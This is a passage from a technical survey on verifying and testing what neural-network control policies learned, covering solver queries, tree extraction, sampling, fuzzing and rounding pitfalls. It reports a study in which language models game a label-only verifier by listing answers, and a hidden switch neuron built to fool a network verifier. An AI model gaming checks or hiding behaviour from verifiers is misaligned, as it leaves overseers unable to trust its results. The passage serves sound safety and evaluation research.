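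The team counted a violation only if the unwanted action scored higher than the others by a margin. They chose a margin larger than the top action's lead in about three-quarters of sampled decisions. For the loops, they divided this margin by the number of steps. An UNSAT answer to a collision query therefore rules out only clear-cut mistakes. Even the two policies that passed might drive into an obstacle when moving forward scores only slightly higher than turning.

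Amir, Corsi and colleagues also measured how cautious the policies were. They used binary search between 0.18 and 1 metre to find the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which a policy would still move forward. One of the two policies that had passed could move forward at slightly over 0.42 metres. The other never moved forward when the obstacle was closer than 0.88 metres, so it may take longer paths or fail to reach a target near an obstacle.

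The team compared the five policies from each seed to see whether more training could undo good behaviour. They looked for cases in which a policy had no full circle in a given direction but a later version did, and found 21 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. PPO's low count is expected, since PPO limits the size of each update.

They repeated the collision queries with a gradient attack, which started at the centre of the input domain and took 40 steps, each in the direction that most favoured the unwanted action. It found 1,421 of the solver's 2,126 counterexamples (67%), including 405 of 765 for DDQN, 671 of 761 for Reinforce and 345 of 600 for PPO. Someone choosing policies by this attack would have accepted as safe many that can collide. More starting points might have narrowed the difference.

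Finally, they ran policies on a real TurtleBot, and those the solver had marked as flawed did show the unwanted behaviour. They don't say how many policies they tried or how often each one failed, so this check shows that the counterexamples can occur in practice but not how often.

### Extracting a decision tree

These queries show that most of the policies break rules their designers would want, but they don't identify the rules the policies follow instead. To find those, an engineer needs a candidate rule. One way to get one is to train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy. Each branching point in the tree compares one feature with a cutoff, and each end point, or leaf, gives an action. The path to a leaf is a readable rule, such as "if nearness is at least 0.5, brake".

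Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that extracts a tree from a trained network:

1. Run the network, and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Run the tree, and record the states it meets together with the action the network would take in each.
4. Add these to the earlier records, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 3.
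5. Keep the tree that performs best.

Running the tree matters because its mistakes lead to states the network never visits, and the tree has to learn what to do there.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake can lose a lot of reward. Let V(s) be the network's estimate of the total reward from state s, and let Q(s, a) be its estimate if the first action is a and the network chooses the actions after that. VIPER samples each recorded state in proportion to V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a). If every action in a state has a Q value between 9 and 10, the weight is at most 1, but if one action loses the game and has a Q value of 0, the weight can be 10. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth of the size of those from ordinary imitation.

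Trees are much easier to verify than networks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a toy version of Pong in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a single ball in play. The tree never loses if every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the same guarantee then applies again. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree divides the states by simple cutoffs, so this condition can be written as linear constraints that a standard solver can check.

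The tree earned a perfect reward in play, but the solver found a starting state from which the tree missed the ball. Bastani and colleagues removed the error by making the paddle slightly longer. This changed the game instead of the policy, but it suggests that the tree missed by only a small distance.

Later work extends the method. *MoËT* (2019) uses a mixture of trees, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extracts trees for several agents that act in the same environment.

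### A proof about the tree is not a proof about the network

Suppose someone extracts a tree from the braking policy using only floors with colours between 0 and 1, and gets "brake if nearness is at least 0.5". A solver can prove that this tree brakes at a nearness of 0.6 on every floor, but the network does not brake at that nearness on a floor of colour −0.4.

More records would reduce such differences, but VIPER isn't designed to maximise agreement with the network. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward an imitator loses, not on how often its actions differ from the network's. The bound covers a version of the method that excludes trees, for which VIPER relies on a heuristic. They also construct a task in which one imitator almost always agrees with the expert but goes wrong at a critical point and earns nothing, while another disagrees in a substantial share of the states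 it meets and still earns nearly the full reward. VIPER's weights favour the second kind of imitator, which is sensible when the goal is a good policy but can mislead someone who wants to know what the network does.

One solution is to use the tree as the policy and discard the network, as Bastani and colleagues intend. The proof then applies to the policy in use, but the engineer has learned nothing certain about the original network.

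The other solution is to treat each leaf as a suspected rule and check it on the network. The conditions on the path to the leaf form P, and Q requires an action other than the leaf's. A tree with 500 leaves needs 500 such checks, which is manageable for a small network. If every answer is UNSAT, the tree and the network agree on the whole domain, and everything proved of the tree's actions holds for the network too. In practice, some answers will almost certainly be SAT, because a network's boundaries usually slant across several features while a tree's follow one feature at a time. The counterexamples then show where the tree is wrong. (A later section covers the related problem of measuring how far two policies can disagree.)

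### Fitting a template to recorded decisions

An expert may know what a rule should look like but not its numbers. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, find the numbers from records of past decisions. Their main example is a robot that drives along a path of eight segments, each of them clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot can't observe the difficulty directly, so it works with three probabilities, p0, p1 and p2, for the three levels. The expert supplies a template for when it should drive at full speed:

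p0 ≥ a, or p2 ≤ b, or (p0 ≥ c and p1 ≥ d).

The expert can add requirements, in this case that a is at least 0.9. The solver then chooses numbers for a, b, c and d. Every recorded decision adds a constraint that the template must be true if the robot drove at full speed and false if it didn't. No choice of numbers is likely to satisfy all the constraints, so the solver looks for the one that breaks the fewest, which is called a MAX-SMT problem. If several choices are equally good, the solver takes the one closest to the recorded values.

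From 3,500 decisions, the solver produced this rule in about 70 seconds:

p0 ≥ 0.910, or p2 ≤ 0.013, or (p0 ≥ 0.838 and p1 ≥ 0.132).

Only 33 decisions broke the rule. Most were close to its boundary, where a simple formula can't be expected to match every choice. Four were far enough away for the method to flag them as unexpected. In one, the robot drove at full speed although the three levels were about equally likely. Mazzi and colleagues had deliberately set one of the robot's parameters wrong, so real errors were likely.

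They could check the flags more strictly on Tiger, a standard problem for which they computed the correct policy. An agent has to open one of two doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. It can listen for the tiger first, but 15% of the time it hears the tiger on the wrong side. The flagged decisions matched the true errors almost perfectly, with average F1 scores of about 0.98 or more out of 1.

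A fitted rule can still describe the policy poorly. In one Tiger example with a badly set parameter, the rule was to listen while neither door's probability of hiding the treasure was above 0.847, and to open a door once its probability reached 0.966. The agent broke this rule in 1,058 of 2,659 decisions, sometimes opening a door when both doors were equally likely to hide the treasure. The rule mainly describes what the expert expected, so it is more useful for finding errors than for predicting the agent.

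The solver in this method uses only the records. The Tiger rule gives no action for probabilities between 0.847 and 0.966, and there is no trained network to query about them because the decisions come from a planner that simulates possible futures before each action. With a trained policy, an engineer could fit a template in the same way and then check the fitted rule against the network, including in states that don't appear in the records.

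### Rules that nobody suggested

A solver can test only the rule it is given, so a policy could follow a strange rule that nobody thinks to check. This seriously limits any single query, but several of these methods need much less than a complete guess. For threshold search, Amir and colleagues had to specify an output, such as slowing down, and mark the relevant features, and the tool found the range. The proportion rule, which they describe as a surprise, emerged from the results of such searches. VIPER needs no suggested rule because it chooses the features and cutoffs itself. An engineer can extract a tree, check its leaves on the network, study the counterexamples and revise the rule.

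Each method can still express only certain kinds of rule. A tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed cutoff, so Aurora's proportion rule would become a long series of cutoffs spread over ten features, and a reader might never recognize it. Full automation also has a theoretical limit. Amir and colleagues point out that finding a useful invariant is undecidable in general, which means no program can do it for every system. Such an invariant divides the states so that the starting states are on one side, the bad states are on the other, and no run can cross between them.

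For a small policy, the leaf queries can resolve the objection. If they all return UNSAT, the tree reproduces the policy's choices exactly throughout the domain, so it isn't missing any rule. But a tree with hundreds of leaves may be nearly as hard to understand as the network.

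## Sampling and gradient search compared with solver queries

Solver queries take work to write and sometimes hours to answer. An engineer could instead run the policy on thousands of random inputs, or follow the network's gradient towards inputs that break a suspected rule. Both methods take much less time and effort, and any counterexample they find is as good as one from a solver. But if they find none, one may still exist, whereas an UNSAT answer from a solver shows that the input domain contains no counterexample.

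### What a clean test proves

If a policy fails with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e^−3 is about 0.05. So after n runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 runs, that bound is 0.03%.

A failure rate of one in a million is well below that bound. At that rate, ten thousand runs have about a 1% chance of producing a failure. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure.

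Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 10,000 episodes would have had no falls about nine times in ten. They also describe a carmaker that needs to show its car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 300 million test miles without an accident.

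The runs have to be independent. Successive states of a single run resemble each other, so 10,000 states from ten runs may provide little more information than ten independent samples.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. For example, an engineer might test the two-neuron braking policy against the rule "brake whenever nearness is at least 0.5", using only floors with colours between 0 and 1. A billion tests would find no violations, and the resulting bound of three in a billion would be correct for those floors. But it would not cover a floor of colour −0.4, where the robot fails to brake at a nearness of 0.6. Tests that resemble training are poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because a shortcut is by definition a rule that works in training.

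Sampling a wider domain helps if the exceptions take up enough of it. With colours from −0.1 to 1, about 0.45% of the domain breaks the rule. A hundred uniform samples would miss every exception about 63% of the time, and a thousand would miss them all about 1% of the time. But this share can shrink quickly as features are added. If Aurora misbehaved only when all ten of its past sending ratios were in the top fifth of their range, uniform sampling would reach that region about once in ten million tries, whereas a solver doesn't rely on random draws to find it.

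### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most of its runs on easy cases, so Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They trained it on records of the policy's own training episodes, because a policy fails more often early in training. To test the finished policy, they drew many starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Finding the humanoid's first failure took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, it took 5 instead of 1,000.

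The same predictor can speed up an estimate of the failure rate. The tester runs risky starting conditions more often than they would normally occur, and gives each failure less weight to compensate. A failure in a condition made 100 times as likely as normal counts as a hundredth of a failure. On average, the estimate equals the true failure rate, provided that every condition in which the policy can fail has some chance of being selected.

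Uesato and colleagues assume that the finished policy fails in ways related to its earlier failures, so their search can miss shortcuts that never caused a failure in training. The mouse that learned to run to the top right corner had always found cheese there in training, so those episodes would not teach a predictor to flag a maze with the cheese somewhere else. The search would also never draw such a maze, because its starting conditions come from the usual distribution.

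Fuzzers search more widely by altering their own test cases. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, explain how one from 2022 works:

1. Start with a pool of random starting states, and run the policy from each.
2. Measure how much the total reward changes when the state shifts slightly. This is the state's sensitivity.
3. Pick a state from the pool, favouring sensitive ones, alter it at random and run the policy from the result.
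4. Save the altered state if the run fails. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it earned less reward than the original or led to an unfamiliar series of states.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

MDPFuzz's main new idea was its preference for unfamiliar runs, which its developers had reported helped it find more faults. Mazouni and colleagues found severe bugs in the original code. In one task, for example, the pool filled with final states instead of starting states. They rewrote the program from the published description and tested it on seven tasks instead of the original four. In most cases, it found more faults without the preference.

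Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five fuzzers and plain random testing 12 hours each on three tasks. On the two simpler ones, random testing came second only to an updated MDPFuzz. It found 5,731 crashes against 5,861 in a task about driving out of a valley, and 8,026 against 11,945 for a two-legged walking robot. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, random testing found 157 crashes and MDPFuzz 291, with two other fuzzers in between. (MDPFuzz's count there varied a lot between repeats, with a standard deviation of about half the average.)

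These policies failed in between 1% and 7% of random tests, so the results are a poor guide to failures that happen once in a million runs. The counts also overstate the number of separate faults, because two crashes count as different if they start from slightly different states. MDPFuzz's crashes in CARLA fell into only two behavioural groups, fewer than the crashes found by random testing did. The fuzzers rarely found crashes from the same starting states, which suggests that each one missed many.

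Fuzzing also requires separating avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones, since some starting positions have no safe way out. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, separately trained policy succeeded from the same start. This is a sensible way to filter out impossible tasks, but it also discards every failure that the two policies share.

### Disagreement between policies

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, also compare policies with each other, but they use a solver. They train several policies for the same task, changing only the random seed, and keep those that earn a high reward. They then choose an input domain that extends beyond the training inputs and measure how far the policies can disagree there.

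The disagreement threshold of policies N1 and N2 over a domain D is the smallest number α such that

d(N1(x), N2(x)) ≤ α for every x in D,

where d measures the distance between two outputs. For Aurora, d is simply the absolute difference. The solver finds α by threshold search. It works on one large network that passes the same input to both policies, and Q requires their outputs to differ by at least a trial value. (The two-copy query for ignored features instead passes two inputs to the same policy.)

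A policy's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with all the other policies. The method removes the quarter of policies with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats this until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

Suppose braking policy A outputs the nearness x1, policy C outputs 0.9 · x1, and the two-neuron policy B outputs ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), where x2 is the floor colour. A and B are identical for floor colours between 0 and 1. For colours from −1 to 1, they can differ by as much as 1: at a nearness of 1 and a colour of −1, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. B and C can differ by 0.9, and A and C by 0.1. The scores are therefore 0.55 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.5 for C, so B ranks first. B is also the only policy that a floor colour can stop from braking.

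The method has to assume that good policies agree and that bad policies go wrong in different ways, because the calculation does not refer to correct braking. Amir and colleagues call this assumption the Karenina hypothesis, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. It is plausible for tasks in which most states have one good response and many bad ones.

They tested it on three tasks, starting each time with 16 policies that had all done well in training:

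- **Cartpole.** The policy moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it. In training, the cart started near the centre of a platform that extended 2.4 units each way. In the tests, it started about 6 units from that centre, on a longer platform to one side.
- **Mountain Car.** The policy drives a car out of a valley. The tests started the car in a different place, rolling backwards, and put the goal further up the hill.
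- **Aurora.** In training, Aurora started by sending at 0.3 to 1.5 times the capacity of the connection. The tests allowed up to 8 times, with little room for packets to queue.

On the new inputs, 11 of the 16 Cartpole policies, 4 of the 16 Mountain Car policies and 9 of the 16 Aurora policies failed. The method removed all of these without using any test results. It kept three policies in each task, and all three did well. It also removed many good policies, including nine of the twelve good ones for Mountain Car, but that matters little to someone who needs only one.

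In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), five of 16 Aurora policies trained with longer episodes failed in the same tests, and the method removed all five. The paper also covers 50 networks trained to add the first two of ten numbers. They trained on numbers between −10 and 10 and were tested on numbers up to 1,000 in magnitude. From a pool of the five best and five worst networks, the method removed all five of the worst.

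The policies were small, with 48 hidden neurons for Cartpole and Aurora and 80 for Mountain Car, but 16 policies form 120 pairs, and each pair needs a series of queries. The two Aurora experiments took 24,000 queries, 12 of which reached the 12-hour limit.

In Cartpole and Mountain Car, the sign of a policy's output gives the direction of the push. Amir and colleagues explain that good and bad policies may push in opposite directions, yet, oddly, their distance formula compares two policies only on inputs where both push the same way. The thresholds for these tasks therefore measure differences in force and miss disagreements about direction, which are more serious. The method still worked, which is encouraging but a little hard to explain.

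### The same method without the solver

The search for the largest disagreement doesn't have to use a solver. Amir and colleagues also tried gradient search, with each step going in the direction that increases the disagreement fastest. It can get stuck at a point where every small step makes the disagreement smaller, even if a much larger disagreement exists elsewhere. Its answer is therefore either right or too low. (On the TurtleBot policies in the previous section, a similar search missed a third of the solver's counterexamples.)

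For the Aurora policies with short training episodes, a single large step found the solver's value for 70 of the 120 pairs, and a series of steps found it for 104. Cartpole and Mountain Car were harder because the search also had to keep both outputs on the same side of zero. It matched the solver on 56 Cartpole pairs and 38 Mountain Car pairs. For another 47 Mountain Car pairs, it failed to find outputs of both signs.

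A separate experiment replaced the solver with 1,000 random inputs from the domain and took the largest disagreement among them. Each version of the method was run with three rules for removing policies: remove the worst quarter, cut at the largest gap between neighbouring scores, or use whichever of these removes more. With the solver, no failing policy survived under any rule.

| Policies | Failed on new inputs | Pairs where gradient search matched the solver | Rules that kept a failing policy, gradient search | Failing policy kept, 1,000 samples |
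|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 11 of 16 | 56 of 120 | 3 of 3 | no |
| Mountain Car | 4 of 16 | 38 of 120 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| Aurora, short episodes | 9 of 16 | 104 of 120 | 1 of 3 | yes |
| Aurora, long episodes | 5 of 16 | 111 of 120 | 0 of 3 | no |
| Addition | 5 of 10 | not tested | not tested | no |

Sampling did about as well as the solver on three of the five sets. It arguably did better on the addition networks. Under two of the rules, sampling kept exactly the five good networks, while the solver version kept only four of them. The method can tolerate a good deal of error because a threshold that is too low matters only if it changes the order of the scores.

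Amir and colleagues conclude that sampling can't replace the solver here. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a thousand inputs is a tiny sample. A network this small can process that many in a fraction of a second, while some of the solver's queries ran for hours. Sampling also failed on Mountain Car, where the policy has only two inputs, position and speed. A grid with a thousand values of each would cover that domain densely and take perhaps a few seconds per policy. In over a third of the Mountain Car pairs, no sample made both policies push backwards, so the sampled thresholds were based on incomplete data. A larger sample might have fixed this. For Aurora, which has 30 inputs, a grid that dense is impossible, so the case for a solver is stronger.

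Another experiment measured agreement by its average instead of its extremes. All 560 groups of three Cartpole policies were run on 10,000 random inputs, and the group whose outputs varied least was selected. That group included a policy that had failed the tests. Two policies can agree in almost every state and still differ in the few that decide whether the pole falls.

### When policies share a shortcut

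The solver makes the disagreement thresholds reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the Karenina hypothesis holds. If C in the braking example were a second copy of B, the two copies would agree perfectly, so each would score 0.5 and A would score 1. The method would then remove A, the only policy that ignores floor colour.

Policies that share a shortcut behave like the two copies of B. Changing the random seed varies a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, but every policy still has the same architecture and training tasks. If these favour a particular shortcut, most of the policies may learn it. A mouse that looked for the cheese would then be the outlier among mice that ran to the corner, and the method would discard it.

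In one experiment, Amir and colleagues tested how well the method works when good policies are scarce. The original Mountain Car pool had 12 good policies and only 4 bad ones, so they made smaller pools with all four bad policies and fewer good ones. They tried every possible choice of good policies and calculated the chance that a random survivor was good. The ranges cover the three removal rules.

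| Good policies | Bad policies | Chance of a good one before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 95–99% |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | 86–97% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 74–88% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 54–63% |

When a pool has two good policies and four bad ones, the method still improves the odds, but it often leaves a bad policy in. The rule that cuts at the largest gap left only good policies in just 31 of the 66 possible pools.

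Being in the minority isn't enough to explain this, because good policies were also a minority for Cartpole and for Aurora with short episodes, and there the method removed every bad one. Presumably those bad policies disagreed with each other more. Amir and colleagues compared the average thresholds of good pairs and bad pairs among the policies that the method had removed. The average for good pairs was less than half the average for bad pairs in Cartpole, about two-thirds of it in Mountain Car, and nearly four-fifths of it in Aurora with short episodes, so good policies can disagree almost as much as bad ones.

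The hypothesis can also fail when a task has more than one good solution. For example, two drivers may safely pass an obstacle on different sides. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single solution and gives no guarantee about the policies it selects.

The inputs that the solver returns may be more useful than the scores for finding out what the policies learned. Each input is a state in which two policies with similar training rewards act very differently, and an engineer can often see which policy is right. The comparison is more informative if one policy can't have learned the shortcut, such as a mouse trained with the cheese in random places.

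### Counting violations

A SAT answer doesn't show whether a policy breaks a rule in one state or in most of them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore compute the violation rate, the share of inputs in the domain on which the policy breaks the rule. For the braking policy and the rule "brake whenever nearness is at least 0.5", the solver returns SAT both for colours from −0.1 to 1 and for colours from −1 to 1, but the violation rate is about 0.45% for the first range and 19% for the second.

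The exact method counts the inputs that break the rule by asking the solver whether a region contains any input that breaks it and any that obeys it. If none breaks the rule, the region adds nothing to the count. If none obeys it, the whole region counts. Otherwise, the method splits the region in half and asks again about each half. The splitting is sure to end because the method treats inputs as rounded to a fixed number of decimals. In a toy network with two input variables rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs (87.7%) broke the rule.

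Exact counting soon becomes too slow. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, which computer scientists believe is much harder than finding one. For networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, exact counting took over three hours, and with five inputs it didn't finish within 24 hours.

A faster method gives a range instead of an exact rate. It finds some violations by sampling, cuts the domain so that about half of these violations fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the remaining region is small enough for an exact count, and multiplying that count by 2^s estimates the number of violations in the whole domain.

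Each violation has a one in two chance of surviving each cut, so the estimate is right on average however uneven the cuts are. A single estimate can still be far too high. The method guards against this by dividing each estimate by 2^β, for a small number β, and keeping the lowest of t estimates. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Each reduced estimate is therefore too high with probability at most 2^−β, and all t of them are too high with probability at most 2^−βt. Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which makes this less than 1%. The lowest estimate is then a lower limit on the violation rate with at least 99% confidence. Counting the inputs that obey the rule gives an upper limit in the same way. (Either limit could be wrong, so the confidence in both together is slightly lower, at about 98%.)

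For one network whose exact rate was 20.78%, the method gave a range of 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes. For one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it gave 2.35% to 5.22% in four hours.

Plain sampling would do better on both. A million random inputs would estimate the first network's rate to within about 0.1 percentage points with 99% confidence, and would take seconds. The faster method's guarantee is also only probabilistic, so it has no advantage in certainty here. It may be worth using when violations are too rare for sampling to find. Exact counting, unlike sampling, proves which regions contain no violations and which contain only violations. Where it is feasible, it could show an engineer exactly where a suspected rule holds.

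The violation rate also gives every input the same weight, so it equals the probability of breaking the rule only if all inputs are equally likely. Marzari and colleagues suggest reading it as that probability, but a robot might operate only on floors from the 0.45% of the domain where the rule fails, or never encounter such a floor.

### Running the policy in its environment

When samples come from real use, a policy meets common states often and rare ones rarely, so its failure rate in those samples is the one its users will experience. That rate can differ greatly from a solver's results. The 780 TurtleBot policies rarely failed in training, but a solver found that nearly all of them could have an avoidable collision.

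Running the policy also accounts for all the consequences of its actions, and the tester doesn't need to know how the simulator works. A solver query about several steps needs constraints that describe how the environment responds, and nobody could write these for a simulator like CARLA, let alone a real street.

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far through perturbation tests, which change something that shouldn't matter, or that should change the policy's behaviour in a known way, and check the result. They hid the opponent in Pong, moved the cheese, and put the stars and moons in new places. Someone has to think of the right change, but a two-copy query requires that too, since an engineer has to choose the feature and the input domain.

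Perturbation tests also work on models far too large for a solver. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) applied one to language models from OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI and Mistral. Each task describes trains and asks for a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" also labels both trains correctly, but it only lists the labels instead of giving a rule. A program that checks only the labels accepts both answers.

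The test renames every train and car, leaves the colours and other properties alone, and checks the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the name train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the original check but fails the second counts as a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, took the shortcut in 368 of them, and the much larger GPT-5 took it in four. GPT-5 mini took it in none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and over 80 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or …", followed by the names of other cars.

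All the models that took the shortcut had learned, or probably had learned, from rewards that a program gives for correct answers. None of the models without this training took it. Such training does not always lead to shortcuts. Of the three OLMo models that had it, two took none, and the third, which had trained for longer, took 13.

Helff and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the check that looks only at labels and the other with the check with new names. The first copy's scores on the two checks separated after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's scores on the two checks stayed together. This was a single pair of runs, but they differed only in the reward.

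Renaming detects only shortcuts that depend on names. If every eastbound train in a task were short, a rule about length would pass both checks, whatever rule the task's designers intended.

A clean test may also reveal little about harder cases. GPT-5 nano took no shortcuts in the 250 easiest tasks, so by the 3/n rule, its shortcut rate on tasks of that kind is below 1.2% with 95% confidence. It took the shortcut in 184 (74%) of the 250 hardest tasks.

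## From a proved query to a claim about the policy in use

An UNSAT answer only proves that a formula about a network has no solution. To conclude that a real robot will always brake in time, an engineer also needs five premises, and an error in any of them can spoil either answer:

| Premise | Error that spoils an UNSAT answer | Error that spoils a SAT answer |
|---|---|---|
| The formula matches the claim in words | It leaves out some unwanted behaviour | It includes acceptable behaviour |
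| The solver's arithmetic matches the deployed network's | Rounding makes the real network break the rule | The real network acts correctly on the returned input |
| The input domain fits the states that occur | It leaves out real states | It includes impossible states |
| The environment model is right (for claims about several steps) | It leaves out events that can happen | It allows events that can't |
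| The features mean what their names suggest | A sensor reads "far" when an obstacle is near | The returned numbers match no real situation |

Errors that invalidate a SAT answer are easier to catch, because the solver returns an input. The engineer can run the deployed policy on that input to see whether it acts as the query specified, then judge whether the state could occur. An UNSAT answer provides no input to test, and running the policy on other inputs is just sampling again, so the engineer has to trust the proof or check it.

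### The formula and the claim in words

A published proof about Aurora, the policy that controls sending rates, appears to be wrong. Amir and colleagues reported proving that Aurora eventually slows down if heavy packet loss persists. In their formula, delays stay near the minimum, every sending ratio is at least 2, and the desired output is negative. The proof used k-induction with k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

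Yang and colleagues checked the same property with their tool Reinfier, for sending ratios between 2 and 100, and reported that it was false. A proof for all ratios of at least 2 would also cover this range, so the upper limit can't explain the disagreement. They attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property in the earlier work. They don't describe the error, but they report that the earlier team confirmed it.

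The original proof is therefore unreliable, but it is less certain that the property is false. Refuting "eventually slows down" takes an endless run in which Aurora never slows down, such as a loop, and not just a few steps. Yang and colleagues also searched for the lowest sending ratio above which the property holds and got 50.11, the same value as for the stronger property that Aurora slows down immediately. Failing several times in a row is harder than failing once, so the value for "eventually" should normally be lower. The two values would match if the "eventually" query covered only one decision, because it would then be the same query as "immediately".

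A second disagreement remains unexplained. Amir and colleagues report proving, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually speeds up on an excellent network, but Yang and colleagues list that property as false according to both tools.

A formula can also be correct but weaker than its description. Amir and colleagues describe a proof that Pensieve, the video streamer, lowers the resolution when downloads are slow and little video is buffered. The formula in their appendix requires only that the highest of the six resolutions isn't Pensieve's first choice. The formula also sets the last segment to the second-lowest resolution, so a policy that jumped from there to the second-highest would pass.

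Such gaps are hard to notice in the query itself. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticize the then-standard query format because it had no formally defined meaning and users had to turn "every input is good" into "some input is bad" by hand. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines in the query file. According to *Vehicle* (2024), people usually write the same specification three times, for three different tools, and can make a mistake each time.

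One remedy is a language, such as Vehicle or CAISAR, in which an engineer writes the rule once, in readable form, and a compiler negates it and produces the queries. The engineer can still write the wrong rule.

Testing the formula before running the solver takes less work. For the Aurora property, an engineer could write down one run in which the sending rate never falls and one in which it does, and check that only the first meets the query's conditions. It also helps to have someone else write a second encoding, since a second tool exposed the Aurora disagreement.

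### Rounding in the deployed network

Most solvers treat a network's numbers as exact, but real computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. In exact arithmetic, the two-neuron braking robot brakes at every nearness of at least 0.5 on floors with colours between 0 and 1. Suppose its computer kept only two significant digits. At a nearness of 0.5 and a floor colour of 0.54, the first neuron's value would round from 1.04 to 1.0. The output would then be 1.0 − 0.54 = 0.46, and the robot wouldn't brake.

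Ordinary computers keep about 7 or 16 digits, so their rounding errors are far smaller. But at a nearness of exactly 0.5, even a tiny error in the wrong direction stops the robot from braking. The rule "brake whenever nearness is at least 0.6" is much safer because the output then has 0.1 to spare.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such errors in image classifiers that nobody had designed to mislead a solver. They used MIPVerify, a solver that should always reach the right answer if it has enough time. For each picture, they followed three steps:

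1. Darken the picture until the solver can only just prove that no small change to it alters the label.
2. Use the solver to find the changed picture that comes closest to altering the label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that picture until the label really does change.

They tried this on 64 pictures, with five standard ways of computing the same network's output. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture that contradicted the solver. One fast but less precise method accounted for 32 of the 82. A network's behavior near a boundary therefore depends on the software and hardware that run it as well as on its weights.

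A network's designer can make the difference between the verifier's result and the deployed network's as large as they like. In the usual 16-digit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^17 changes nothing, so 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 comes out as 0, while 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 comes out as 1. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a neuron around this sum in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. The deployed network added the 1 last and got 1, but the verifier MIPVerify got 0.

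The neuron served as a hidden switch in a network that classifies handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is slightly bright, the network changes its answer to the next digit. Small changes could therefore produce a wrong answer for every test picture, but MIPVerify reported that they could do so for only 4.38%, the same as without the switch.

Zombori and colleagues also found a defence against this trick. They changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which didn't affect the network's accuracy. About half the time, such a change turns the switch off permanently. In a case where the switch still worked, the solver detected it for 98.3% of the test pictures.

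The trick depends on a neuron designed to deceive the solver, and training is unlikely to produce one by accident. For a small policy like Aurora, rounding probably matters only when a rule barely holds. The obvious precaution is to add a margin. To protect an UNSAT answer against rounding, the margin has to make Q include near misses, so that UNSAT means the policy stays clear of the boundary. The TurtleBot team's margin did the opposite and let near misses pass. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed margin guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify its own rounding errors. The engineer needs to base the margin on a calculated limit on the error.

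That limit has to hold for every order in which the computer might add the numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard file format for networks doesn't record the order, and that graphics processors may use different methods of calculation on different runs. Converting a network to that format is also largely manual work that can introduce errors, and even a solver with perfect arithmetic would be analysing the converted network rather than the original.

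Whole-number arithmetic avoids much of this trouble because the order of addition doesn't affect the result, as long as the numbers don't grow too large for the computer. For policies with few possible inputs, enumeration also avoids much of it, because it can run the deployed program itself on every input.

### Checking a proof

Some solvers contain bugs, as ACT's wrong answers in the 2026 competition suggest. Running several solvers on the same query, as Reinfier can, may reveal a bug in one of them, but it won't reveal a mistake in the query, because they all receive the same one.

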